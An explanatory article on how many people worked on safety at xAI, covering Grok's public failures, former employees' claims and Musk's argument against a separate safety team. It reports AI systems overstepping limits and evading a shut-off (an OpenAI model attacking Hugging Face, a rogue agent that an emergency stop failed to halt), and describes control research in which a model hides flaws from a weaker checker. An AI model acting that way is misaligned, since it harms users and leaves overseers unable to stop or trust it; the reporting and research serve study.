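# The size, remit and authority of xAI's safety team

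## xAI, Grok and the kinds of work called safety

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company, and Grok is its chatbot: a program that answers questions in ordinary language, searches the web, and makes and edits pictures. Elon Musk, who also heads the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, founded xAI in 2023, and SpaceX has owned it since February 2026. People use Grok through its own website and phone apps, in Tesla cars, and on X, the social network that used to be Twitter, where its replies appear in public.

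Former employees have said that xAI had almost nobody working on safety. Musk has responded that safety is everyone's job. Both claims are hard to assess without knowing which organisation and date the speaker means, and which of several quite different kinds of work they count as safety.

### From start-up to division of SpaceX

Musk founded xAI with 11 AI researchers, several of them from Google DeepMind, on 9 March 2023 and announced it publicly on 12 July, according to Quartz. He set it up in Nevada as a public-benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a for-profit company to a stated public purpose as well as to its shareholders. It had dropped that status by May 2024. Six of these 12 founders had left by February 2026, according to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026).

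Grok came out in November 2023, at first only for X's highest-paying subscribers. Musk promoted it as a "maximally truth-seeking" alternative to chatbots he considered "woke", and it had fewer restrictions than some of its competitors. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, described an "Unhinged Mode" whose replies xAI advertised as objectionable and offensive. Some of what a critic would call a safety failure was therefore a selling point for xAI, which complicates any later judgement of the company.

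In March 2025 xAI bought X, which Musk also owned, in an all-stock deal that Fortune (2026) valued at $33 billion. The purchase took effect on 28 March, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. The same corporate group then employed the engineers who built Grok and the staff who moderated the network where Grok posted.

SpaceX bought the combined company on 2 February 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cites people familiar with the deal as saying that it valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Musk controlled both companies, and SpaceX accounts for both mergers as transactions between businesses under common control.

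Four months later SpaceX sold shares to the public. Its prospectus of 3 June offered 555,555,555 shares at an expected $135 each, or about $75 billion. onvista's *SpaceX schlägt Erwartungen und weist Milliarden-Gewinn aus* (2026) confirms $135 as the final price. Musk expected to keep roughly 82% of the votes, mostly through a class of shares that carry ten votes each. As a listed company, SpaceX now has to describe its AI business in filings with the US securities regulator. It risks legal liability if those filings mislead investors, although the regulator does not vouch for their contents.

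xAI later changed its name twice. Musk had said in May 2026 that it would stop being a separate company within SpaceX, and on 6 July it became SpaceXAI, as Engadget reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). On 4 October he agreed in a post on X to change the name again, to SpaceXSI. President Trump had told the United Nations that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake and had pressed for "super intelligence" instead, according to Jalopnik's *Why SpaceXAI Is Rebranding As SpaceXSI* (2026). By the end of the month, SpaceX's quarterly results listed the AI business as "SI", and Kovar (2026), in *SpaceX Launches Grok AI Partner Program*, covered a new reseller scheme under the full name.

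The unit is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. Most of the evidence about its safety staff dates from before either change, when everyone called it xAI, and that remains the least confusing name for it.

The organisation has kept changing its structure as well as its name. In November 2026 it dissolved the team of about 60 people behind Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, according to a New York Times report that the German finance site finanzen.net relayed in *SpaceX-Aktie* (2026). Any headcount at xAI therefore needs a date, because a figure for 2025 may be a poor guide to the end of 2026.

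### Six jobs that share a name

"Safety" at an AI company can mean at least six kinds of work, and the people who do them often have little training in common.

Content policy is the writing of rules about what the product may produce, such as what Grok should do when somebody asks for nudity. Musk gave one such rule in January 2026: in the United States, with adult settings switched on, Grok would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", roughly what an R-rated film may show. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation from early 2026 by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, quotes the rule. The policy writer must still decide how to tell an imaginary person from a real one, what to do when a figure's age is unclear, and which rule applies in a country with stricter law.

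Product safety staff turn such rules into safeguards in a released product. These are technical measures such as filters on what users ask and what the model returns. After the image scandal, xAI advertised a job that involved building machine-learning models to find and deal with abuse, spam and child-safety violations.

Trust and safety work, which predates chatbots, is done by platforms such as X. It includes writing rules for posts, reviewing reports from users and removing material, whether a person or a machine made it. One standard task is to compare uploaded pictures with a database of known images of child sexual abuse. This works well for old images, but a picture that an AI tool has just edited is new, so it does not automatically match anything in the database. A person familiar with X's filters described this gap to the Post. Good moderation on X could not make up for a missing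 filter in the image generator.

Tests for catastrophic risk measure how much a model could help someone cause mass harm, for instance with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. Testers might take a version of the model that has had its refusals removed, ask it the questions someone would need answered to make a virus spread more easily, and have virologists judge whether the replies help more than a search engine would. Safeguard tests instead check whether the released model refuses such requests. When SpaceX launched Grok 4.7 in September 2026, it claimed record scores on two benchmarks, LatchBio and HackerBench. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, describes them as tests of how well a model blocks malicious requests in biology and cybersecurity. These results, which the company reported itself, measure refusal and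 don't show how much help a user would get after finding a way around it.

Safety training happens during post-training, the stage after a model's initial training in which developers shape its behaviour and tone. A worker might compare two replies to a request for a bomb recipe and mark the refusal as better, and further training then makes such refusals more likely. At xAI, the human data team oversees hundreds of "AI tutors" who label Grok's outputs. Whether this kind of labelling makes a model safer depends on the instructions workers receive. Former employees told the Post that xAI at first advised people on several teams to skip sexual material so that the chatbot would not learn to make it, but that this rule had changed by the summer of 2025. One person who worked with the image generator was told that it was fine to label AI-made nudes.

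Finally, some research aims to keep models under control in case a capable system pursues something its developers did not intend. In one common experiment, researchers instruct a strong model to hide a flaw in the code it writes, have a weaker but more trusted model check the code, and measure how often the checker catches the flaw. This work involves no customers and usually produces a paper or a procedure.

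### Why the count moves

The best-known figure for the size of xAI's safety staff covers only one team. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that the AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and they described its job as preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with the app. By that description, its work is closest to catastrophic risk. The count excludes the safety teams at X and the human data team, and it does not obviously include the senior leaders described in the same article as overseeing product safety and model behaviour.

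One could instead count xAI's whole safety function, meaning everyone who does safety work on any team. That would include the moderators at X and the engineers who maintain Grok's filters. If it also includes every tutor who ever marks a refusal as the better answer, the total runs into the hundreds. The total also depends on how part-time work is treated, since an engineer who spends one day a week on refusals could count as a whole person, a fifth of one, or not at all.

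Each of these ways of counting is defensible, but mixing them is misleading. Comparing xAI's two or three specialists with a rival's entire safety staff exaggerates the difference. Pointing to moderators and tutors does not answer the complaint about specialists, because a person trained to remove abusive posts usually cannot tell whether a model would help to make a pathogen. Musk's position is even harder to test by counting, because if safety is part of everyone's job, the count is the size of the company.

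### Grok's public failures

Most of Grok's best-known failures fall outside the narrow remit of the team that the Post counted, so they are weak evidence about how well that team did its work. They are better evidence about the other kinds of work called safety, and about ordinary management.

In February 2025 users noticed a new instruction in Grok's system prompt, the standing text a chatbot receives before each conversation. The instruction was to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and made the change without asking anyone. He said xAI reversed it once users pointed it out.

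Babuschkin thought the episode showed the system "working as it should", since xAI lets users read its prompts. Outsiders did catch the change that way, but only after it had gone live, and in the account Nolan reports, Babuschkin mentions no check that would have stopped it beforehand. Having a second person approve an edit is ordinary software practice, and none of the six jobs quite covers it.

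In May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. *xAI Blasts Off*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the replies as false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans and reports that xAI blamed a rogue employee. If both of the company's explanations are true, a single employee could alter what Grok told the public in February, and this was still possible three months later.

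The "MechaHitler" posts, named after what Grok called itself, appeared in July 2025. Nolan recalls that Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks across X, and that xAI had to change the chatbot. The relevant kinds of safety work are post-training, which shapes what a model tends to write, and product safety, which might have caught the posts before they reached the public.

The largest failure ran from late December 2025 into January 2026. In December, xAI had merged its image-editing tools into X, which let anyone with an account alter a photograph. Users had Grok edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis and sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, and that 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

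These are estimates by an outside group, and "sexualised" is a wider category than "naked" or "illegal". Musk's reply that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" could therefore be accurate even if the estimates are right. The estimate works out at one sexualised image of a child every 41 seconds. If the true rate were a tenth of that, Grok would still have made about 200 a day.

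The trouble began before December. The person who worked with Grok's image generator told the Post that requests to "undress" someone had been frequent since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. This is one anonymous worker's impression, but the behaviour was also public. A post on X in June about Grok's edits of photographs of real women drew more than 27 million views.

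California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission all opened investigations. xAI restricted image generation to paying accounts and started recruiting for new safety roles. X said it would block pictures of real people in revealing clothing wherever the law forbids them, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. The Post later found that users in the United States could still make such pictures in the app. Meanwhile, Grok's average daily downloads between 1 and 19 January were 72% higher than in the same part of December, according to the market intelligence firm Sensor Tower.

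## The dispute over whether xAI has, or needs, a safety team

In February 2026 two former employees told a reporter that xAI did next to no safety work. Musk replied on X that safety was everyone's job and that a separate department would be a sham. He did not claim that xAI had a safety team, so the two sides nearly agreed on whether it had one at the time. They disagree about whether anybody was doing safety work, and about whether a company that builds powerful AI needs people whose main job is to check it.

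### Two former employees

Two men, speaking anonymously, gave these accounts in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026). The technology site The Verge published the article on 13 February, in a week when two more of xAI's co-founders quit.

One, who had left earlier in 2026, said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." By his account, the company had let its safety team go, which contributed to Grok's turn towards sexual content, and little review remained beyond basic filters for content such as child sexual abuse material. The other, who had left before that month's reorganisation, said there was "zero safety whatsoever" in either the image model or the chatbot. He said engineers put their changes straight into the live product and that for a long time no human reviewed them. He also thought Musk was deliberately making the model "more unhinged" because Musk saw safety as a kind of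 censorship.

These claims are serious, and both men were in a position to make them. An engineer knows whether a colleague has to approve his code before the public sees it, even if he isn't on a safety team. Both men described the same lack of review, and Grok's public record in 2025 is what one would expect from a company that checked little before release.

Taken literally, though, the two accounts don't quite match. Filters for child abuse material are a safety measure, so the man who mentioned them was not describing "zero safety". The phrase "for a long time" also suggests that some human review had begun before the other man left. Neither man's job is public, so it is hard to tell how much of the company each could see. Someone who worked on the chatbot might know little about tests of whether it helps with biological weapons. Even people who have worked for Musk can only infer what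 he privately believes about censorship.

The "dead org" source's explanation of the sexual content is hard to reconcile with the dates. People were asking Grok to undress women in photographs in spring 2025, and xAI launched a sexualised anime companion that July. The Washington Post counted two or three people on the AI safety team for most of that year. If xAI dismissed them around the turn of 2026, their departure cannot have caused a change that was already well under way. He may have meant an earlier dismissal or a different group. Whether these people were "let go" or resigned also matters, because a dismissal would be xAI's own decision to do without them.

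The "dead org" source asked for anonymity because he feared retaliation. Both men also complained that xAI was always catching up with competitors, so safety was not their only complaint. Several people who left at that time were starting AI companies, though Field does not say whether either man was among them. Anyone who still held shares after the SpaceX merger had a reason to keep quiet. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* repeats the claims from The Verge's reporting, so it does not independently confirm them.

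Four months later, a critic came forward under his own name. Devin Kim, an engineer who worked on Grok and left in September 2025, sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court, claiming that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns. He now heads a think tank on AI safety (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). Kim says he complained repeatedly that xAI was not prioritizing safety, and that he worried Grok might encourage discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction (Сизов, *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*, 2026).

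Kim made his claims under his own name in a legal filing, which makes him easier to hold to account than an anonymous source. But he has an obvious interest in the result, he filed days before SpaceX's share sale, and a complaint contains only one side's allegations. Kim also says he worked on reassessing Grok's political bias and discriminatory tendencies after the "MechaHitler" posts. This counts against the broadest version of the criticism, because it means at least one person at xAI was doing safety work in the summer of 2025, whatever his team was called.

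### Researchers at rival companies

Outside criticism began earlier. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, days after the "MechaHitler" posts, without a system card. A system card, also called a model card, is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what dangers it found.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to do safety research at OpenAI, wrote on X that xAI's handling of safety was "completely irresponsible". He said he had hesitated to post because he worked for a competitor. He argued that without a system card, nobody outside the company could tell what safety training Grok 4 had received. He also objected to the new companions, which he saw as an attempt to amplify the existing problem of emotional dependence on chatbots. TechCrunch collected his posts and others in *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry ‘reckless’ safety culture at Elon Musk’s xAI* (2025).

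Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless". He conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their release practices, but said they, unlike xAI, at least did something to assess safety before release and wrote down what they found.

Marks could not have known whether that last claim was true, because an outsider can see that a company has published no report and how its chatbot behaves, but not which tests it ran and kept private. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had run "dangerous capability" evaluations on Grok 4, but he gave no results. Marks then asked which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards, as reported by Nolan (2025) in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

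Al-Sibai's *Ring The Alarm* distinguishes the accusation that xAI refused to publish its safety work from the accusation that it might not have done any. The first was correct in July 2025. It mattered because xAI had signed commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about its models' capabilities and its risk assessments. xAI published a model card for Grok 4 in August 2025, after the criticism. The only evidence that xAI had done no testing is the lack of a report, and Hendrycks, the one person with inside knowledge who spoke publicly, denied it. He had a tie to xAI to protect, but as the head of a safety nonprofit he also had something to lose by making a false statement.

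Marks had better evidence in Grok 4's behavior. Users found that on political subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians, it would search for Musk's opinions before giving its own. xAI explained that the model, when asked what it thought, reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion and so looked up what xAI or Musk had said. The company also found that when users asked Grok its surname, it searched the web and returned the "MechaHitler" joke. xAI quickly changed Grok's instructions and published the new wording, but only after the model's release. Asking a chatbot for its opinion on a political dispute is one of the simplest tests, and one person could have run it in an afternoon.

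Barak and Marks work for companies that compete with xAI for customers and staff and have safety failings of their own. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model, and Google took months to publish one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in the same summer that none of them was dealing adequately with the risks of advanced models. These failings do not refute the two researchers' claim that xAI was worse than its rivals. Steven Adler, who used to lead safety teams at OpenAI but no longer worked for any of these companies, made a milder version of the complaint about the whole industry.

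### Musk's answer

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) posted some of the former employees' quotes on X without comment, and Musk replied to him there. Mowshowitz reproduces the reply in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. "Everyone's job is safety," Musk wrote, and it was "not some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He said that neither Tesla nor SpaceX has a safety team, yet Tesla makes the safest car and SpaceX the safest rocket. He added that NASA trusts SpaceX's Dragon capsule more than any other to fly its astronauts.

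Musk expanded on this view in a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month. He said he did not expect humans to control an AI vastly more intelligent than they are, but that they could try to give it the right values, above all a strict regard for truth. He praised Anthropic's work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and likened its use to debugging. He also insisted that building AI is mostly engineering rather than research. If he is right, a model's safety depends on how its makers train it, and a department that inspects the finished model comes too late to make much difference.

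He also described a way to hear bad news without such a department. In his technical reviews, he wants the people who report to his managers to speak one by one and without preparation, so that nobody can polish the account beforehand. An engineer who thinks a model is unsafe could say so directly to the one person who can certainly stop it, which is better access than most safety teams have.

Musk's reviews would depend on engineers being willing to speak. "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants," the "zero safety" source told The Verge. If that is accurate, the reviews will miss the information they are meant to bring him. If it is one disgruntled man's view, they may work well. Kim's lawsuit also matters here, because engineers who believe that xAI fired a colleague for raising safety concerns will be slower to raise their own.

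Spelled out, Musk's argument has five steps, of which he left the last unsaid:

- Everyone who builds a product is responsible for its safety.
- A separate safety department has no power and exists to reassure outsiders.
- Tesla and SpaceX have no safety team.
- Tesla nevertheless makes the safest car, and SpaceX the safest rocket.
- What works for cars and rockets will work for AI.

Hardly anyone disputes that builders are responsible for safety, but that doesn't rule out having specialists as well. As thezvi points out, security, recruiting and legal compliance are also everybody's job in a sense, and companies still employ people to do them. When nobody in particular owns a shared duty, it is easy to neglect, especially if each engineer has a deadline and can reasonably assume that somebody else ran the test. For shared responsibility to mean much in practice at xAI, one would want to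 see a named person who answers for each serious risk, time set aside for testing, and no penalty for an engineer who delays their own launch. Musk's post mentions none of these, and it does not respond to the claim that changes went live without review.

Musk's remark about powerless departments is a fair warning, and NASA's history supports it. But he treats the lack of power as inherent to such departments, when a company's leaders decide how much authority its safety team has. At xAI that decision is Musk's, and he could address the weakness he describes by giving his own team the right to block a release.

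### Do Tesla and SpaceX have safety teams?

SpaceX does have a safety team. Hans Koenigsmann for years ran a group there called build and flight reliability, and Bill Gerstenmaier, a former head of human spaceflight at NASA, took it over in 2021. The group's work includes checking that a rocket is fit to fly and investigating when something goes wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration's licensing regulations also require a launch operator to appoint a safety official who can examine every part of its ground and flight safety operations and independently monitor whether it follows its own procedures. That official reports problems to a mission director, who makes the final decision to launch.

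Tesla is a less clear case. thezvi contradicts Musk by pointing to Tesla's environmental, health and safety team, but staff with that title usually deal with worker injuries and pollution, not how a car behaves in a crash. Tesla's crash laboratory is better evidence. Its engineers, who have appeared in the company's own publicity, are safety specialists, though they may well work within vehicle engineering.

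That suggests a more charitable reading of Musk's post. He may have meant that neither Tesla nor SpaceX has a separate department that second-guesses its engineers. Tesla might fit that description, but SpaceX fits it badly because it has a reliability group and a safety official. Even on this reading, Tesla's example would support putting safety specialists among the engineers, but the former employees said that xAI had hardly any such specialists anywhere in the company.

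Musk's claim about how safe the products are is better supported, at least for Dragon. It has carried NASA astronauts since 2020, and in March 2025 it brought home the two astronauts Boeing's troubled Starliner had taken to the space station. The claim that Tesla makes the safest car is harder to establish. In 2018 the American road safety regulator told Tesla to stop claiming that official tests showed the Model 3 was the car least likely to injure its occupants, because frontal crash ratings can only compare vehicles of similar weight. thezvi disputes Musk's claim by reporting that three chatbots, including Grok, named Mazda as the safest make and a fourth chose Volvo, but chatbot answers are very weak evidence.

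However good these records are, Tesla and SpaceX achieved them under outside supervision, not just by making safety everyone's job. NASA engineers spent years examining Dragon's design and test results before the agency certified it for regular crew flights. Regulators can ground a rocket or make a carmaker recall its cars. No American agency had comparable power over the release of a chatbot when Musk wrote his post. In May 2026 xAI, Google and Microsoft said they would give the US Commerce Department early access to their models for review, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. A letter on the risks to SpaceX's investors counted xAI's arrangement for government testing as a recent improvement, according to coverage on the website of the campaign group Encode AI. The arrangement is an outside check, but it began after Musk had made his argument.

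The comparison's deeper weakness is that the two companies' failures hurt different people. When a rocket explodes, SpaceX loses the rocket, the customer's cargo and months of work, so its engineers and owners badly want what a safety inspector wants. When Grok undressed a woman in a photograph, the harm fell on her. xAI may even have benefited commercially at first, as Grok's downloads rose sharply in the weeks of the scandal. Engineers can be relied on to look after safety when failure would ruin their own product, but they have much less reason to when the product sells partly because it has few limits.

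### The case for a separate check

NASA learned from the loss of the space shuttle Columbia what happens when safety staff depend on the people they check. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day and asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

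In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board held NASA's organisation as responsible for the disaster as the foam. Managers were under pressure to meet a February 2004 deadline for a stage of the space station's construction. Engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. NASA had plenty of safety staff, and some of them attended the meetings at which managers discussed the foam, but they raised no challenge of their own. The shuttle programme paid for much of their work, which left them poorly placed to oppose it.

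The board recommended an independent engineering authority that would set the technical requirements, decide on any exceptions to them, and have its own budget and no responsibility for schedule or cost. It also wanted NASA's headquarters safety office to have direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff. Musk could argue, with some justification, that NASA had a safety department and it was too weak to help, but the board wanted to strengthen that department and fund it separately.

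*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), by the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett, adapts for AI companies a scheme that banks and other large firms use to divide up this work. The first line is the researchers and engineers who build a model and are responsible for its risks. The second is risk specialists, who provide expertise and monitor and challenge what the builders do. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are working and reports to the board, so its findings don't have to go through the managers it has examined.

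Suppose a team is about to release a model unusually good at biology. The engineers would test it and propose safeguards. A risk specialist might object that they had tested it only with questions in English, or had not tried to get round the refusals. An auditor might later find that managers had overruled such objections in four of the last five launches, and tell the board. Schuett argues that this arrangement reveals risks that nobody has been covering, and gives directors a more accurate picture than managers alone would.

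In this three-line scheme, "everyone's job is safety" describes the first line. Musk is right that this line has to exist and that no number of inspectors can replace it, but he proposes to have only that line. Adding the other two would help xAI less than it would most companies, because an auditor there would report to a board on which Musk, who controls most of SpaceX's votes, has the last word.

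Musk has since accepted the principle of outside review, saying in July 2026 that AI companies should review one another's most advanced models before release (Fortune, 2026). At a conference in Los Angeles that September, he compared this to having competitors correct your homework and raise the alarm, instead of correcting it yourself, according to ABC Color's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026). He wanted xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies to take part. He said the method would not be perfect, but that the chance of finding problems would be "dramatically" higher. His rivals had not agreed to it, according to Digi24's *Companiile americane și chineze de IA, față în față*.

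This can be reconciled with Musk's post in February. An internal safety department answers to the company's boss, while a competitor has a strong incentive to report faults. But under his plan each company would run its own safety tests on the others' models, so xAI would need people to design those tests, run them and understand the results. Musk also said that month that when many people from Anthropic and OpenAI call their models very dangerous, "we should believe them". Legum (2026) quotes the remark in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, with some suspicion about the industry's motives. Barak and Marks came from those two companies, although the model that worried them was xAI's.

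### When a safety team is a formality

The best reply on Musk's side is that a safety team can make a company less careful. Engineers may assume that the team is taking care of safety. The team depends on those engineers to tell it what they are building, and may learn of a launch too late to change much. Meanwhile, the company can point to the team whenever a journalist or regulator asks about safety. Schuett concedes part of this in a second article, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), where he lists friction and capture by senior management among the limits of his proposal.

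OpenAI's recent experience gives the reply some support. David Robinson, who led its work on safety transparency, left in the autumn of 2026 after more than three years and wrote that its safety culture was broken. He said the company deals with problems only after they happen, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He cited an OpenAI model's attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and a later case in which an emergency shut-off failed to stop a rogue agent. OpenAI had dedicated safety staff throughout, but they did not prevent either incident.

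But Robinson reached the opposite conclusion to Musk. He wants AI companies to bring in safety experts from nuclear engineering and aviation, and to build in enough redundancy that no single mistake can lead to disaster. He complains that OpenAI works with far less redundancy and rigour than those industries. We also can't tell from one company's failures how many more it would have had with no safety staff, and OpenAI may be running more powerful systems than xAI, with more that can go wrong.

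Musk may be right that a safety team with no authority, budget or early access to a model is worth very little. But neither NASA's history nor OpenAI's suggests that having no team works better, and the two companies he offers as proof employ safety specialists and answer to outside regulators. His claim could still be true of xAI if its engineers do the safety work themselves, but his post did not include the facts needed to tell whether they do.

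### The facts in dispute

Five questions of fact separate the two sides, and each can be checked at least in part.

- How many people worked on safety? The Post's count for the AI safety team is very low, but it isn't zero.
- What did they handle? "Zero safety" and "everyone's job" both blur the difference between filtering abusive images and testing for catastrophic risk.
- Could anyone other than Musk stop a release? Field reports that the new organisation chart showed no safety team, and that many decisions about what to ship took place in a group chat that included Musk. If engineers could and did hold things up there, his account gains a good deal.
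- Did xAI hire more safety staff after Grok's failures? It was advertising safety jobs in January 2026, weeks before Musk dismissed the idea of a safety department. Either he was describing something narrower than his words suggest, or his company was not following his theory.
- How does xAI compare with its rivals? The critics say that it falls well below a standard which other companies also sometimes miss. Any test of that claim has to allow for companies of very different sizes.

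## How many people worked on safety

In February 2026 Siddiqui and colleagues reported in the Washington Post, citing two unnamed people, that xAI's AI safety team had "just two or three people for most of 2025". Musk and xAI did not answer the newspaper's detailed request for comment, and X did not answer a separate one. Their silence is weak evidence of whether the number was right. A month earlier, when Gold asked xAI for comment for the CNN article *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, the company was answering all press inquiries with an automatic message that read "Legacy Media Lies".

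The Post interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, as well as people familiar with Musk's thinking, and the two sources for the count could come from any of these groups. Someone who sat beside the team would know its exact size, while a moderator at X might be repeating office talk. But a colleague could easily tell a team of three from a team of thirty, and an error of one or two people would not matter much. The phrase "for most of 2025" is vaguer, because it leaves unclear which months are excluded and whether the team was larger or smaller then.

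That team dealt only with major harms such as cyberweapons. According to the same account, a small group of senior leaders who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour had other important duties. Three of these leaders announced in December 2025 that they were leaving. The team's two or three members may already include the leader who oversaw AI safety, so the team and the three leaders together come to between four and six people, plus any leader who stayed. This count leaves out everyone who worked under the head of product safety.

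xAI also had a group called Safety Operations, which enforced the rules for both X and Grok. An advertisement for its manager, xAI's *Manager, Safety Operations*, describes a team that acts on content that breaks the terms of service, handles appeals and labels data for safety projects. It gives no number of staff. It does list "minimizing existential risks" among the effects of the manager's work, an odd thing to expect of somebody who processes appeals, and a sign of how loosely the company used the vocabulary of safety when it recruited.

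X's own safety staff are also hard to count. Gold cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that in November 2025 X laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety. Without the size of that team, the report shows only that the number of staff fell.

### Seven names

Court papers, news reports and personal web pages name seven people who had some responsibility for safety at xAI: Dan Hendrycks, Jimmy Ba, Norman Mu, Alexander Pan, Devin Kim, Vincent Stark and Alex Chen. At most three of them appear to have been on the team that the Post counted.

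Hendrycks, an outside adviser, has the longest connection. Musk recruited him to advise xAI in 2023. His Center for AI Safety had more than a dozen employees that year, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*. That November, *xAI org chart* (Beltran, 2023) listed a dozen technical staff at the company, none with a safety title, and put Hendrycks on a separate "advising team". He took a symbolic salary of $1 and no shares, according to his contributor profile on a Singapore government website (SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks*, 2025). He therefore had less money at stake than an employee would have had when he defended xAI's testing of Grok 4. By the end of 2025 he was also advising Scale AI, which supplies training data (MATS's *Dan Hendrycks* lists both roles). He was still xAI's safety adviser the following February, according to Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI’s Founding Team* (2026).

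The fullest description of what Hendrycks did comes from Kim, in the *Complaint* (2026) that his lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed to open his case against xAI. Kim says he asked to speak to Hendrycks about safety before accepting a job. By his account, he complained to Hendrycks and Ba in December 2024 that safety had too few resources, and from June 2025 he and Hendrycks studied Grok's political and racial bias together. When Ba dismissed Kim that September, Kim phoned Hendrycks from the meeting, and Hendrycks objected that there was no basis for the dismissal. If this is accurate, Hendrycks took a real part in the work. But he had a nonprofit to run, so a count of xAI's employees should leave him out.

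Ba is harder to classify. He was a co-founder of xAI, and when he left in February 2026, Observer described him as having led AI safety there, while Nolan described him as responsible for both research and safety. Kim, who reported to him, alleges that Ba called AI safety "useless" and resisted guardrails for Grok 4. Both accounts could be true, since a manager can be responsible for work he considers useless. Ba also had research to run, so it would be misleading to count him as working full-time on safety.

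Mu, Pan and Kim are the most likely members of the team of two or three. In November 2025, Norman Mu's Bluesky profile gave his job as "AI Safety @ xAI", and Gold reports that he led the company's post-training and reasoning safety team. Alexander Pan wrote on his website, "I work on safety at xAI," and Kim names him as a member of the AI safety team in August 2025. Kim says he himself moved to the team full-time in July 2025, after the "MechaHitler" posts. Before that, he mainly built and ran the tools xAI's researchers used.

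If Mu and Pan were both there all year, the team would have had two members until July, three until Ba fired Kim on 15 September, and two again until Mu left in December. These numbers closely match the Post's figure and would explain why its sources gave a range. This is a guess, because neither Mu's nor Pan's profile gives a starting date, and the team may have had other members whose names never became public.

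Kim's lawyers allege in the complaint that after his dismissal "most of the safety team left xAI". That fits this reconstruction badly, because if only Mu and Pan remained and only Mu left, just half of the team left. Kim may have been counting colleagues in product safety and model behaviour, or there may have been at least one more specialist.

Headcount is also a rough measure of how much work was done. Pan was finishing a doctorate at Berkeley while working at xAI, so he may not have been full-time. Kim began the study of Grok's bias in June, a month before he joined the safety team, so a count of the team that month would not have included him even though he was doing safety work.

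### Did xAI dismiss its safety team?

Siddiqui and colleagues did not name the three senior people who announced their departures in early December. They are almost certainly the three whom Gold had already reported announcing their departures on X at about that time: Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu; and Alex Chen, who led post-training work on Grok's personality and behaviour. Their jobs match the three areas in the Post's account, and both articles place the announcements in the weeks before the image scandal.

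The articles differ on which team the three belonged to. Gold writes that all of them had worked on xAI's "already small safety team", but the Post describes the senior leaders separately from the AI safety team. If both meant the same team, three people would have left a team of two or three, with Pan apparently still on it. Gold was probably using "safety team" in a wider sense. Chen's job shows why the boundary is hard to draw. The "MechaHitler" incident showed that Grok's personality matters to safety, but much of the work on a chatbot's personality is about making it entertaining.

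Two months after these announcements, one of the former employees who spoke to Field, the man who called safety a "dead org", said that xAI had let its safety team go. The evidence favours resignation for the three who left in December. Each announced his own departure, and Mu reportedly wrote in his farewell that leading the safety team had been a privilege. But this evidence is weak, because people who lose a job often leave politely without saying why.

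Kim's complaint is stronger evidence. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, wrote only that most of the team "left", although alleging that xAI later fired his colleagues would have helped their case that the company punished him for his safety work.

It is less clear why the three left. Gold's source, who had knowledge of the situation at xAI, said that Musk held a meeting around that time and "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image and video generator. That could well lead a head of product safety to resign, but Gold does not report that Stark or either of the others left for that reason.

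Kim was "let go", if his account is right. He says Ba told him that the safety project was "not working out" and that they should part, and later gave shifting reasons. xAI may dispute the reason for his dismissal in court, and the dismissal of one engineer doesn't show that a whole team was let go.

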